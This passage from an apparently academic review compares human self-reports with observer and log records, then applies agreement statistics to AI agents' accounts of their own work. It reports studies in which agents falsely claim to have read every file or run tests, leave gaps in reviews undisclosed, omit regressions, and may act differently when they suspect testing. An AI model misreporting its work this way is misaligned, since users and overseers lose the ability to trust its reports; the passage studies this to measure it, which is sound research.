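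These leftovers average zero by construction, so they show which acts people inflate more than others, but not whether people inflate overall. In a direct comparison on the 15 desirable acts, an average of 57% of the students reported doing the act more often than the observers had counted, 24% reported less often, and 19% were exactly right.

The excess on hidden acts may not be error, as Gosling and colleagues acknowledge. The least observable act on their list was taking the opposite view "just to be contrary". An observer can see someone disagree, but only that person knows whether they did it to be contrary.

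### Sound recordings of ordinary life

People may behave differently in a staged meeting, so Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), recorded ordinary life. Eighty students wore a small audio recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when. Research assistants listened to about 300 clips per person and noted whether the student was watching television, arguing, sitting in class and so on. Before the recording began, the students had rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Friends, parents and partners rated them on the same questions. Vazire and Mehl compared these ratings with the share of clips in which each behaviour occurred.

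The recorder gave the researchers a measure of behaviour that came from neither the students nor their friends. Earlier studies of everyday behaviour had checked self-ratings against further self-reports, and had found that people judged their own behaviour more accurately than others did. But someone who misjudges themselves in one questionnaire may well do so in the next, so such a test favours self-ratings. Most people also expect self-ratings to be more accurate. Vazire and Mehl asked 61 other people how accurately we can predict our own behaviour and that of people we know well, and their ratings were higher for self-prediction on every behaviour except laughing.

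The recordings did not bear this out. Over the 20 behaviours, the students' ratings correlated with the recordings at 0.26 on average, and so did the pooled ratings by friends and family. A single friend did almost as well, at 0.23. The averages hide a good deal of variation:

| Behaviour | Self-ratings | Ratings by friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
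| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Spending time outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

With fewer than 80 people in the study, many of the differences between the columns could be due to chance. The students predicted their own behaviour reliably better than their friends and family did only for arguing, and reliably worse for attending class and talking one-on-one. Combining self-ratings with ratings from friends and family explained about 4% more of the differences between people than either did alone.

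Vazire and Mehl's study offers little support for the idea that people report observable acts more accurately. They checked whether observability explained differences in accuracy between behaviours and found no effect for self-ratings. They consider the test inconclusive because it covered only 20 behaviours, all of which had to be audible on a recording.

The study could not measure in hours or minutes how much students inflated their reports, because they rated themselves against the average person. A student who knew exactly how much television she watched could still answer wrongly if she misjudged how much other people watch. Students tended to rate themselves above average for laughing and below average for arguing and crying, which looks like self-flattery, but their friends and relatives rated them about as favourably.

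The researchers dropped reading, sports and sleep from the study because the assistants could not reliably recognise reading by its sound and the students took the recorder off for the other two. The students could also delete clips before handing them over, although they removed fewer than one in ten thousand. And because they had rated themselves first, they could have spent the next four days acting to match their answers. Vazire and Mehl mention this as a slight advantage for the self-ratings, which makes it more notable that friends' ratings were just as accurate.

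The students had described their general behaviour. Sun and Vazire, in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (2019), asked whether people notice how their behaviour changes over a day. For a week, 248 people wore the recorder and rated themselves four times a day. Observers rated them from the clips, and the researchers analysed 2,938 of these moments. People could tell when they were being more outgoing or more conscientious than usual. There was weaker evidence that they could tell when they were being more agreeable.

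A weak result of this kind could mean that people do not know when they are being rude, or that an observer who has only scraps of sound cannot tell. *Most of us have some insight into our personality traits* (Singal, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that Sun and Vazire favour the first explanation for agreeableness, because it consists largely of how a person comes across to others. For neuroticism, which consists mostly of inner feelings, they think the limits of the recordings are the more likely explanation. Their explanation for agreeableness fits the committee study, where the observers had video and the self-reports of agreeable acts were still poor.

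In *This Examined Life*, Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) used the same four-day recordings to score how well each student knew themselves, which none of these correlations measures. For each student, they correlated the student's 17 self-ratings with how often the recorder had caught each behaviour, relative to the other students. Friends and relatives of students with higher scores reported better relationships with them. The researchers warn against the common shortcut of treating people who do not overrate themselves as accurate, since some of them may underrate themselves just as badly. In the committee study, this shortcut would have grouped the 24% who reported too few desirable acts with the 19% who were right.

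### Supervisors and phone logs

Studies of people at work usually compare employees' self-ratings with a supervisor's opinion. Heidemeier and Moser pooled 115 samples and found a modest correlation of 0.22 between the two, or 0.34 after correction for measurement error. In the 89 Western samples, employees rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. The 0.22 correlation is close to the 0.19 between the students in the committee meeting and a single observer, though the tasks have little in common. Some of the disagreement must come from the supervisors, who agree only moderately with one another.

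Heidemeier and Moser found that agreement depended mainly on the type of position and on whether the ratings used non-judgemental indicators of performance, such as sales, which can be counted. Agreement should be closer on such indicators if the committee study is a guide, because people in it reported observable acts more accurately. How generously employees rated themselves also varied with the setting and with the format and content of the rating scale. A figure such as "a third of a standard deviation" therefore depends on the questionnaires as well as the people who filled them in.

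People's accounts of their own behaviour correlate only moderately with the record even when the question is simple and software does the counting. Parry, Davidson and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021), compared how much people said they used their phones, social media or other digital media with what software had logged. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the correlation was 0.38. This is higher than the correlation for job performance, but low enough to suggest that vague questions and fallible supervisors are not the whole problem.

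The averages were no more accurate. In 49 comparisons, the mean report came within 5% of the logged mean only three times. It was too high in 23 cases and too low in 23. Overall, people reported 1.21 times as much use as the logs recorded, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so it is not clear that people overestimate in general. Reports can also correlate strongly with logs while being far too high or too low on average. In one small study, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use when the log had recorded four, yet the correlation between reports and log was 0.87.

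Parry and colleagues looked for conditions under which people report their media use more accurately. The correlation with logged use was about the same for phones and social media, and for how long people used a medium and how often. It was lower, at 0.25, for questionnaires about "problematic" use, which are meant to capture whether use is excessive or out of control and probably measure something other than the amount of use.

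The logs had flaws too. Some software counts a program running in the background as active use, and its coverage can have gaps. People may also change their habits because they know software is tracking them. Parry and colleagues still consider logs more trustworthy than self-reports and advise researchers to stop treating self-reports as accurate indicators of what people do.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

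When two people have done a job together, comparing their accounts can sometimes reveal an exaggeration without any record. John Lennon once put his share of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby" at 70%, while Paul McCartney put his own share of the song at 80%. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) uses their quarrel to introduce research on "over-claiming", which in this literature means claiming too much credit for joint work.

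In a classic 1979 study, Ross and Sicoly asked husbands and wives what share of various household activities they were each responsible for. According to Schroeder, each couple's shares added up to 103% on average. Spouses claimed too much of the shopping and child care, but also too much of the blame for starting arguments and making a mess.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), predicted that the excess over 100% would grow with group size, because members of larger groups have more of other people's contributions to overlook. They found this among co-authors of academic articles and among MBA study groups. In study groups of eight or more, members' claims added up to over 140%.

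People do not end up in large or small groups at random, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as they could in a minute, then estimated what percentage of the team's squeezes had been theirs. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six. When members of the larger teams estimated only their own share, without first estimating everyone else's, the total was about 123%.

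These errors are small per member. In a team of six, the true shares average 16.7%, and a total of 123% means that the average member claimed 20.5%. A total above 100% shows that somebody claimed too much, but it doesn't show who. A total of exactly 100% doesn't prove that anyone was right, because one person's overclaim can offset another's underclaim. The counters could settle such questions for the handgrip teams, but most joint work, including "Eleanor Rigby", has no counter.

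### Memory, access, ambiguity and motive

Forgetting is the obvious explanation for wrong answers about phone use. Parry and colleagues note that people have particular trouble recalling things they do often and in passing, and many people look at their phones for a few seconds while doing something else. Poor memory should produce both overestimates and underestimates, and comparing people's answers with the logs revealed both. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the students' errors about the committee meeting, which lasted 40 minutes and had just ended when they answered.

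Gosling and colleagues mention a study by Robins and John that tested memory more directly. It used the same group task, but some participants watched themselves on videotape before rating their performance. Their ratings agreed with the observers' no better than ratings from memory did. Watching the tape is probably the closest people come to the position of an agent whose log is still in its context. But the participants were judging how well they had done, and a tape might help more with counting jokes or interruptions.

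The videotape result is also evidence against the explanation that people and their observers disagree because they have access to different information. Participants who watched the tape had seen what the observers saw, and the disagreement remained. Outside the laboratory, though, differences in access clearly matter. Friends and students each predicted some of the behaviour on the four-day recordings that the other could not. Researchers who study job performance already choose their sources with this in mind, since an employee who quietly takes long breaks knows more about them than the supervisor does. *Blind Spots in Assessing and Predicting Key Dimensions of Job Performance* (Schroder, Ingold and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically ask supervisors how well employees do their tasks, but often ask the employees themselves about counterproductive behaviour.

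Two people may also see the same act and describe it differently. Gosling and colleagues imagine a woman so caught up in what she wants to say that she doesn't notice the other speaker has not finished. She would deny interrupting, and by her own definition of the word she would be right. Such ambiguity would explain why observers who disagreed with one another about an act mostly disagreed with the students about it too. Across the 34 acts, agreement among observers correlated at 0.65 with agreement between observers and students. Ambiguity is harder to apply as an explanation for acts that the observers coded consistently, although observers who share a definition of "interrupting" may not share it with the person on the tape.

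The students on the committee over-reported creditable acts in particular. Memory and ambiguity alone do not explain that pattern, which suggests that the students wanted to look good, to themselves or to others. Those who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire exaggerated more, especially about taking charge and changing other people's minds, but the correlation was only 0.27. On a typical desirable act, 43% of the students did not exaggerate. Gosling and colleagues conclude that self-enhancement is not a general law of behaviour.

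Research on shared credit gives further reason to doubt that vanity is the main cause. The behaviours studied include squeezing a handgrip, which hardly anyone's self-respect depends on, and starting arguments, which few people want credit for. Schroeder distinguishes egotism, the wish to appear better, from egocentrism, which is paying more attention to one's own part than to anyone else's. In the MBA study, some students had to list the other members of their group before estimating their own share. They did not have to estimate anyone else's share, so nothing prompted them to make the shares add up to 100. They still claimed less than students who had not made the list, although listing names would give someone who wanted credit little reason to claim less.

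If inattention is the cause, people should sometimes claim too little. *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) also traces mistaken claims to people's focus on their own contributions, and its title covers errors in both directions. Someone who did almost nothing on a neglected project might report a tiny share of the work because they overlooked that the others did almost nothing either.

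## The view that report and log can be scored like two raters

In the committee study, observers had to count each student's acts from videotape. A harness produces similar counts of an agent's acts by running the agent. If researchers could compare students' self-reports with videotapes, they should be able to compare an agent's reports with its logs, and there are reasons to expect better results.

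The report and the log describe the same countable acts. When an agent claims to have read 20 files, the log has an entry for every file the agent opened. Counting those entries gives a second number on the same scale as the first, which is necessary for calculating bias and Lin's coefficient.

The log is also a better criterion than human observers can provide. Gosling and colleagues' pooled counts had an average reliability of 0.69, so even perfectly accurate self-reports would have correlated with them at only about 0.83, the square root of 0.69. Vazire and Mehl's recorder caught only short samples of each day. A complete log contains every tool call, and two people who count the opened files by the same rule will get the same number.

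Researchers can also give an agent the same task many times with no memory of earlier runs, which they can't do with students in a committee meeting. Smyth and colleagues gave each model the same file-review task 20 times, and Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. With that many runs, a researcher can tell whether an agent regularly overstates what it did or did so only once.

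### Five sessions in numbers

Suppose an agent works through five sessions and ends each one by stating how many files it has read. The table gives two versions of its claims:

| Files read according to the log (Y) | Claims, first version (X) | Claims, second version (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |

In the first version, the agent always claims exactly twice the number of files it read, so a user who knew this could halve the number. The correlation is 1 and the mean bias is 15 files. The claims have a variance of 200, the log counts have a variance of 50, and the covariance is 100, so Lin's coefficient is 200/475, or about 0.42. The limits of agreement run from about −0.5 to 30.5 files, which makes a consistent error look erratic. Taking logarithms, as Bland and Altman advise, would reveal the constant ratio.

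In the second version, the claims do not vary, so $r$ is undefined, but the bias is 35 files and Lin's coefficient is 0.

The same habit could produce both versions. Suppose the agent reads only part of a folder but always claims to have read all of it. If the five folders contain 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 files and the agent reads half of each, the result is the first version. The correlation is perfect because larger folders raise both numbers, although the claim depends only on the size of the folder. If the agent works on the same folder of 50 files each time and reads more of it in some sessions than in others, the result is the second version. A correlation between report and log therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researcher chose. Dividing both numbers by the size of the folder removes the effect of folder size. The agent then claims 100% in every session of both versions, but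 it read an average of 50% in the first and 30% in the second.

Constant answers also occur in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, although it did give way, and more often in some subjects than in others. They score a constant answer as a correlation of zero, which lets them calculate averages, but from the average alone a reader can't tell a model that always gives the same answer from one whose answers vary at random.

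### What each measure needs

Few reports contain the numbers that these calculations need. The voucher agent wrote "every file", not "nine files". A researcher could do what Gosling and colleagues did and hand the agent a form at the end of the session, asking how many files it read, how many it edited and how often it ran the tests. The measures would then transfer as follows:

| Measure | What has to change | Data required |
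|---|---|---|
| Mean-level bias and limits of agreement | Nothing, but shares or ratios are better if tasks differ in size | A number from the agent and the matching count from the log, for enough runs to estimate the spread |
| Pearson's and Lin's coefficients | The researcher must allow for task size | Claims and counts that both vary |
| Kappa | The researcher needs a rule for acts that the report does not mention | Yes-or-no answers about the same list of acts in every run |
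| Polynomial regression | Nothing | A third variable to predict, such as the number of defects the agent missed, and many runs |
| Cronbach's components | Models take the place of the people rated, and kinds of act take the place of their qualities | Counts of the same acts for several models |
| Social relations model | Models must judge one another's runs as well as their own | Several judges for each run and several runs for each judge |
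| Over-claiming technique | Files take the place of names and events | Answers about a list of real and invented files |

Kappa has the same weakness with agents as with the two companies' safety courses. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents formalise advanced mathematics so that a computer can check it, then report whether they solved the problem. An independent grader agreed with 2,959 of 2,969 reports (99.7%), and all ten errors were false claims of success. Kappa, however, depends on how many attempts failed. It would be about 0.67 if 20 had failed and 0.99 if half had. The reports were about outcomes, so the result does not show how accurately the agents would have described their steps.

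Asking an agent for numerical self-reports might change how it works. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested for this in Contexto, a word game that ranks each guess by how close its meaning is to a hidden target word. Models proposed words as part of an automated search and stated the probability that a proposal would rank in the top 100. The researchers compared 25 matched pairs of runs, with one run in each pair including these self-reports and the other omitting them. The model solved every game, and the researchers detected no difference in the number of guesses.

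The stated probabilities were much too high:

| Model | Average stated chance of reaching the top 100 | Share that reached it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

The models stated these probabilities before they saw the ranks, so the table shows bad forecasts rather than false accounts of finished work. It also shows that average error and correlation can diverge in language models, as they did for the two teams of clerks. Gemma was the best of the three at giving higher confidence to better guesses, with a median rank correlation of 0.45 in the right direction, against 0.23 for Qwen and 0.21 for Ministral. But it also had the largest gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Pan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for seven of the 150 runs because the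 outcomes varied too little.

A score that an agent predicts as it hands in its work is closer to a report. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected such predictions from agents doing tasks in astrophysics and genomics, and subtracted the actual scores. On average, the agents overestimated their scores. The error fell sharply when they received a full recipe for the task or had a tool that scored their work before they submitted it. An agent's bias therefore depends partly on the conditions it works under.

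### What takes the place of the person

In a study of self-other agreement, each pair of scores describes one person. With agents, a pair could describe the model, the model together with its harness, or a single run. A user deciding whether to believe a particular report needs to know about the run that did the work and produced the report. A company choosing between coding agents needs to know about the model and harness together, because it is buying both. A developer who wants to train a model to report more accurately needs to know what the model contributes.

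Runs of the same agent can differ a great deal. Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 configurations, varying the model, the instructions, the time limit and other settings, and ran each one five times on each of four tasks. Among the runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. Mustahsan and colleagues measure this with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5 on the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, so about 70% of the variance for GPT-4o was between runs.

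Some behaviour varies much less between runs. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on personal dilemmas, 20 times per dilemma. Even where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Treating runs as separate people would not work well for this kind of behaviour, because the runs would differ too little from one another.

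The harness can also affect how models compare. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed some 30,000 runs from 22 benchmarks using generalizability theory, a method that Cronbach helped to develop for separating sources of variance in test scores. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models did better with one harness and some with another. These figures are for task success and may not hold for the accuracy of reports. But Smyth and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so any difference in how the two overclaim could come from the model, the harness or both. Their four open-weight models all ran in Claude Code, which makes those four easier to compare with one another.

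The same method can separate the sources of overstatement. Let $d_{mtk}$ be the number of files that model $m$ claims on task $t$ in run $k$, minus the number in the log:

$$d_{mtk} = \mu + M_m + T_t + (MT)_{mt} + e_{mtk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is the model's general tendency to overstate, and $T_t$ is the tendency of the task to produce overstatement in every model. $(MT)_{mt}$ is what is peculiar to this model on this task, and $e_{mtk}$ is the variation between runs. Two invented models with two runs on each of two tasks might give these differences:

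| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 and 11 | 19 and 21 | 15 |
| Model B | 3 and 5 | 5 and 7 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 13 | 10 |

The models' averages are 5 above and 5 below the overall average of 10, and the tasks' averages are 3 above and 3 below it. Adding these effects predicts 12 files for Model A on Task 1, but its average there is 10. This difference of 2 is the effect of combining that model with that task, and the other three combinations also differ from their predictions by 2. Each run differs from the average for its combination by 1. Squaring these differences gives 25 for models, 9 for tasks, 4 for combinations and 1 for runs. They add up to 39, the average squared distance of the eight numbers from 10. A full analysis would also correct each component for the noise in the ones below it.

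Once researchers have estimated the components, they can work out how to spend their runs. Adapted to overstatement, the formula that Hardy and colleagues use for the reliability of a ranking of models becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_h}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_h n_r}}$$

for $n_t$ tasks, $n_h$ harnesses and $n_r$ runs of each combination, where $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others. Suppose the variances are 4 for models, 8 for model and task, 4 for model and harness, and 40 for runs, and the budget allows 200 runs per model:

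| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs of each combination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.69 |

Repeating a single task is the worst use of the budget, even though being able to repeat a task is one of the attractions of studying agents. With only one harness, reliability could never exceed 0.5, however many tasks the researchers added. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in real data, where infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of a ranking by at most about 0.1.

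### Too few models for a correlation

Most correlations in research on people compare different individuals. The equivalent for agents is whether models that claim to have read more files also read more. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, which is a lot for a study of agents. If a correlation across 12 models came out at 0.40, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.79. With 25 models it would run from 0.01 to 0.69. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 either way would take about 270 models. Running each model a thousand times would make the 12 data points more accurate but wouldn't add any more. The 12 models also provide less information than 12 independent people would, because several come from the same developer and probably share much of their training.

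Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the correlation within each model, over many runs or conditions. This measures something different, whether a model claims more when it does more, but that is often more useful for a user to know. Researchers can measure bias without comparing models, and 200 runs can be enough to measure it well for one model.

### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

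Several studies have compared language models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, mostly using personality questionnaires. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-control, then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts; chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to users.

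Broad traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the questionnaire may have been part of the problem. To test this, an overlapping team asked 11 models what they intended to do in the particular task that followed (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They calculated correlations within each model over about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Correlations varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

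When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation from the questionnaire, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. The questionnaires had versions describing opposite policies, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. The questionnaire therefore caused some of the agreement within a conversation. An agent also writes its report in the same context as its work, but it does the work first, so these correlations can't be used to estimate how accurate its report will be.

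Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, replaced the human traits with habits that matter in language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The new questionnaire gave very consistent scores, but across the 25 models they correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour at an average of only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70). Wordiness scores correlated at only 0.12 with the models' actual word counts, the kind of criterion a log would provide. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that models' self-reported values were poor predictors of their advice. Many models reported that they favoured thinking before acting, yet often recommended the impulsive option.

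Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about "capable AI agents in general", a control that studies of agents' reports could copy. Across nine tests of behaviour, the models' self-predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.04, or 0.24 if they were first given the exact test questions. Given the same questions, their predictions about agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. The self-predictions therefore mostly reflected knowledge of AI assistants in general, which Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. The models also rated themselves more favourably than the generic agent, understating harmful behaviour by a further 9 to 15 percentage points. A researcher studying agents' reports could show another model only the task, ask it to guess how many files the agent had read, and check whether the agent's own number was closer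 to the log.

All these questionnaires ask models what they are generally like or what they would do, so poor results do not show that an agent will misstate what it has just done. None of the studies applies the measures of self-other agreement to an agent's account of its finished actions. Smyth and colleagues come closest, using the tool calls to calculate what share of the files each run touched, but a judge then sorts the run into one of four categories, such as an admitted gap or an overclaim. Their logs already provide Y for more than a thousand runs. If they also asked each agent how many files it had read, they would have X and could calculate the bias and limits of agreement for every model in its harness.

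## The view that this is fact-checking and not agreement between raters

In one of the runs that Smyth and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs, each in its own file. It told the user that it had read all 240 "in full", but text from only one of the files had reached it. A study of self-other agreement could enter the claim as X = 240 and the log's count as Y = 1. On the fact-checking view, that misdescribes the case, because a log entry is not an opinion. An employee can answer a low rating by saying that the supervisor is too strict, but the agent can't answer that way when the log shows that its claim is false.

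In Bland and Altman's terms this is calibration, with the log as the standard and the report as the instrument under test. Kappa and the simple intraclass correlation suit it badly, since swapping the report and the log leaves them unchanged. A fact-checker would take the claims one at a time and ask whether the log shows each to be true, shows it to be false, or leaves it unsupported. The report from the voucher task contains at least seven:

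| Claim | Verdict | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited checkout.py | True | Call 5 |
| The double discount is gone | Unsupported | No call tried the new code |
| The agent read refunds.py | True | Call 4 |
| refunds.py handles vouchers correctly | Unsupported | The file's text, but no test of it |
| The agent reviewed every file | False | Full text of two files out of nine |
| The agent ran the tests | False | Only a word search |
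| The tests pass | Unsupported | Nothing either way |

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose an agent edited ten files and lists ten, but the list includes one file it didn't edit and omits one it did. The mean bias is zero, although the report contains two errors. The user may look for a change that doesn't exist and may never review the one that was omitted. Fact-checkers therefore count false claims and omissions separately.

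*AgentSWE* gives an idea of what a separate count can reveal. It marks a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it, which is "false" in the table above. It marked nine reports on building and optimising agents this way, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. Subtraction would count this as an understatement, but the agent also left out four regressions (results that had got worse) that it had recorded for the version it delivered.

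### How OverclaimBench checks a review

Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, OverclaimBench, applies fact-checking to claims about scope. It has five tasks:

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
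| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief | 519 | 3 |

Nothing in these tasks forces an agent to leave files unread. The tools work, no files are missing, and even the largest collection, the proofs, would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. The prompts also ask the agents to explain how they scoped the review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files hasn't fully answered the prompt.

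Twelve models made 1,140 runs, 100 each except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks and made 40. Under the benchmark's lenient rule, one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as touched, yet the agents touched every file in only 366 runs. In the other 774 (67.9%), a judge model compared what the agent had delivered with a list of the files it had and had not touched. The judge recorded an admission if the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete, an overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it never touched, and an undisclosed gap, which Smyth and colleagues call "omission", if the agent did neither. They count overclaims and undisclosed gaps together as misleading.

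| Model | Incomplete runs | Overclaim | Undisclosed gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
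| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| All models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, but the models differed in how they did it. Grok-4.6 made false statements far less often than any other model, but it left the gap undisclosed in about two thirds of its incomplete runs, so it misled users as often as Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed there was none. In one proof review, it told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

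Checking every claim in a report can still miss an undisclosed gap. In a run of the release task, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced 61 routes through the program. Smyth and colleagues note that every number in the statement is true. But a model can compile a file without reading it, and the contents of 85 files had never reached GPT-5.6-terra. To notice this, a checker has to know what the user asked for as well as what is in the log.

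The lenient rule favours the agents. In one proof review that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs when only 57% of their lines had reached it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. A stricter rule would probably count some of these runs as overclaims.

Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they read less than a tenth of the text as in runs where they read nearly all of it. Like the invented agent's constant answer of 50 files, the claim therefore gives the user almost no information about how much the agent read.

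### Planted defects and delegated reading

Smyth and colleagues tested whether overclaims are harmless, as they might be if the agent had skipped only files that did not matter. They planted 15 defects and recorded which lines an agent would need in order to find each one. The agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had reached it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

| Verdict on the run | Chances to report a defect | Missed |
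|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Undisclosed gap | 650 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but they had warned the user. Their rate is high partly because agents made such admissions more often in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. The 1.8 figure pools the same five tasks, so it may also partly reflect which tasks the agents tended to leave unfinished.

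In the main runs, agents could choose whether to hand some of the reading to subagents. A further experiment of 1,200 runs removed that choice. Three Claude and three GPT models did each task 20 times with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction not to.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
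| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaims among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews, but whether it improved the reports depends on which of the last two rows is used. Smyth and colleagues use the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews and conclude that subagents do not make agents more honest. That share clearly rose for the Claude models and was close to 100% in both conditions for the GPT models. But delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, so the two columns of that row cover different sets of reviews. Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews left. For a user who doesn't yet know whether a review is complete, the last row shows how likely the report is to be misleading,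 and that risk fell by a third.

Within each of the two model families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often a model misled the user when its review was incomplete.

They also warn against generalising from their rates. They used only five tasks, and repeating those tasks does not add variety. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, and if models overclaim more when they think nobody is checking, the true rates are higher.

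### What agents get wrong in everyday coding

Real coding sessions contain a wider range of false claims. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 of them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues started from annotations in this category and kept cases in which the agent had conceded the point. They compared 339 of the disputed claims with the records and sorted them into eleven subtypes:

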